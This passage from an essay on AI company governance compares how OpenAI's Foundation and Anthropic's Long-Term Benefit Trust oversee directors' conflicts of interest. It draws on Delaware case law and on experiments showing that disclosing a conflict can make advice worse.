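The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders who could sue its directors, so enforcement rests largely with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They have some advantages over investors because they can demand documents and negotiate conditions before a deal closes, as they did with OpenAI in 2025. But they also oversee thousands of other charities and answer to voters who seldom think about nonprofit boards. An investor who has lost money has more reason to spend five years investigating a director's personal ties. Musk's case shows that donors can do little instead, since he lost despite his wealth because he sued too late.

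OpenAI's business arm, the Group, has shareholders, and any of them could bring an ordinary derivative suit over disloyalty. Suing a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission is harder, because Delaware requires the people suing to own at least 2 per cent of the company if it is unlisted. At OpenAI's value of $852 billion, that would be about $17 billion of shares. If OpenAI lists, $2 million of shares will be enough, so far more people could sue over the mission. However, SB 21's presumption would also begin to protect the Group's directors.

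With no shareholders to sue, no court considered whether Taylor was independent when he and Summers oversaw the WilmerHale investigation. Like the Stanford professors in the Oracle case, the two had joined the board after the events and were judging a powerful chief executive. McCauley had also questioned Taylor's long acquaintance with Altman. Under the Oracle ruling, Taylor would have had to prove his independence, and a judge could have examined that acquaintance. Under *Beam*, a court would have presumed he was independent, and a long acquaintance would not have been enough to prove otherwise.

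Hiring a respected law firm doesn't settle whether a committee is independent either. Nobody challenged the independence of the Oracle committee's lawyers, but the court still rejected the committee's recommendation because the two professors made the decision. The judge in that case could examine the committee's full report, whereas OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have now

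An AI company can use disclosure to warn the other directors about a tie, and recusal to keep the person who has it out of the decision. If something has already gone wrong, it can commission an outside investigation. It can also give trustees with no financial stake the power to choose directors. Recusal works best when the tie affects only a few identifiable votes, as Altman's stake in Helion did. It is less suited to Zilis's tie to Musk, which was not limited to a few such votes.

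OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict of interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and set up a whistleblower hotline. Outsiders have had trouble judging its rules. In its tax filings, OpenAI promised for years to give the public copies of its conflict of interest policy on request, but it refused when *Wired* asked for its governing documents, the magazine reported in January 2024. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors. Because the two boards overlap, an Altman ally among the directors could help choose the people who supervise him and also be one of them.

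Anthropic gives people with no financial stake in the company the power to elect some of its directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company described five trustees who hold a special class of shares. These shares let them elect a growing number of directors, rising to a majority. By May 2025 they had chosen two, the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's board chose the first five.

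| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseers? | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
| Who appoints the company's directors? | The Foundation | The trust, for a share designed to reach a majority; shareholders choose the rest |
| Who can remove or overrule the overseers? | Other Foundation directors; a court, if an attorney general sues | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent |
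| What has the company published? | Directors' names, the structure and a summary of the 2024 investigation | Trustees' names and the general design, but not, in 2023, the size of the majority needed to override them |

Anthropic's trustees are further from management than OpenAI's directors, because their main power is to choose the board rather than sit on it. But Anthropic's investors can override the trustees, a power OpenAI's investors don't have over the Foundation. Trustees might hesitate to make an unpopular decision if large shareholders could respond by abolishing the trust, and outsiders can't judge that risk without knowing how many votes abolishing it would take.

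Neither arrangement deals directly with friendship. Anthropic's requirement that trustees have no financial stake would not exclude an old friend of the founders. Paul Christiano, who was among the first trustees and left in 2024, had worked with Dario Amodei and shared a house with Karnofsky. His knowledge of AI safety was reason enough to choose him, but under the *Marchand* ruling, a court could still have asked how long and how close those relationships were. A company could ask its trustees the same questions and publish a short answer without exposing anyone's private life.

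### Can disclosure make advice worse?

Disclosure is the easiest of these tools to adopt and probably the most common, but it works only if people use what they learn. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this on fewer than 150 students. Some students estimated the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more if they were accurate. Each received advice from another student who had seen the jar up close.

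One group of advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate. The other group earned more if the estimate was high, and the experimenters disclosed this to half of the people that group advised.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

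Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advice by $4, perhaps because advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given warning. The estimators took about $6 off the advice when they knew about the conflict and $3.35 when they didn't. The extra $2.67 was too little to offset the $4 increase, so the estimators, whom disclosure was supposed to protect, made worse estimates and earned less, while the advisers earned more.

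The same researchers found a similar problem in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), when people estimated house prices. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure weakened when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A board could create both conditions by having its lawyer disclose a chief executive's conflict of interest and then voting without the chief executive in the room.

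Other experiments are more favorable to disclosure. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that the harm from disclosure can disappear when advisers deal with the same people repeatedly and have a reputation to protect. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one if they would have to disclose it. That may be the strongest argument for disclosure at an AI company. A founder who would have to tell the board about a stake in a supplier may decide not to buy it, but he is unlikely to cut ties with a brother or a friend of 15 years to avoid disclosing the relationship.

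Directors have more information than students looking at a jar, and they can ask questions, reject a proposal or hire their own expert. They also meet the same chief executive every few months, which should discourage exaggeration but may make it more awkward to challenge him. None of these experiments studied friendship. A student who knows that an adviser earns more from a high estimate can lower her own, but a director who learns that two colleagues once shared a house may not know in which direction that could bias their judgement, or by how much.
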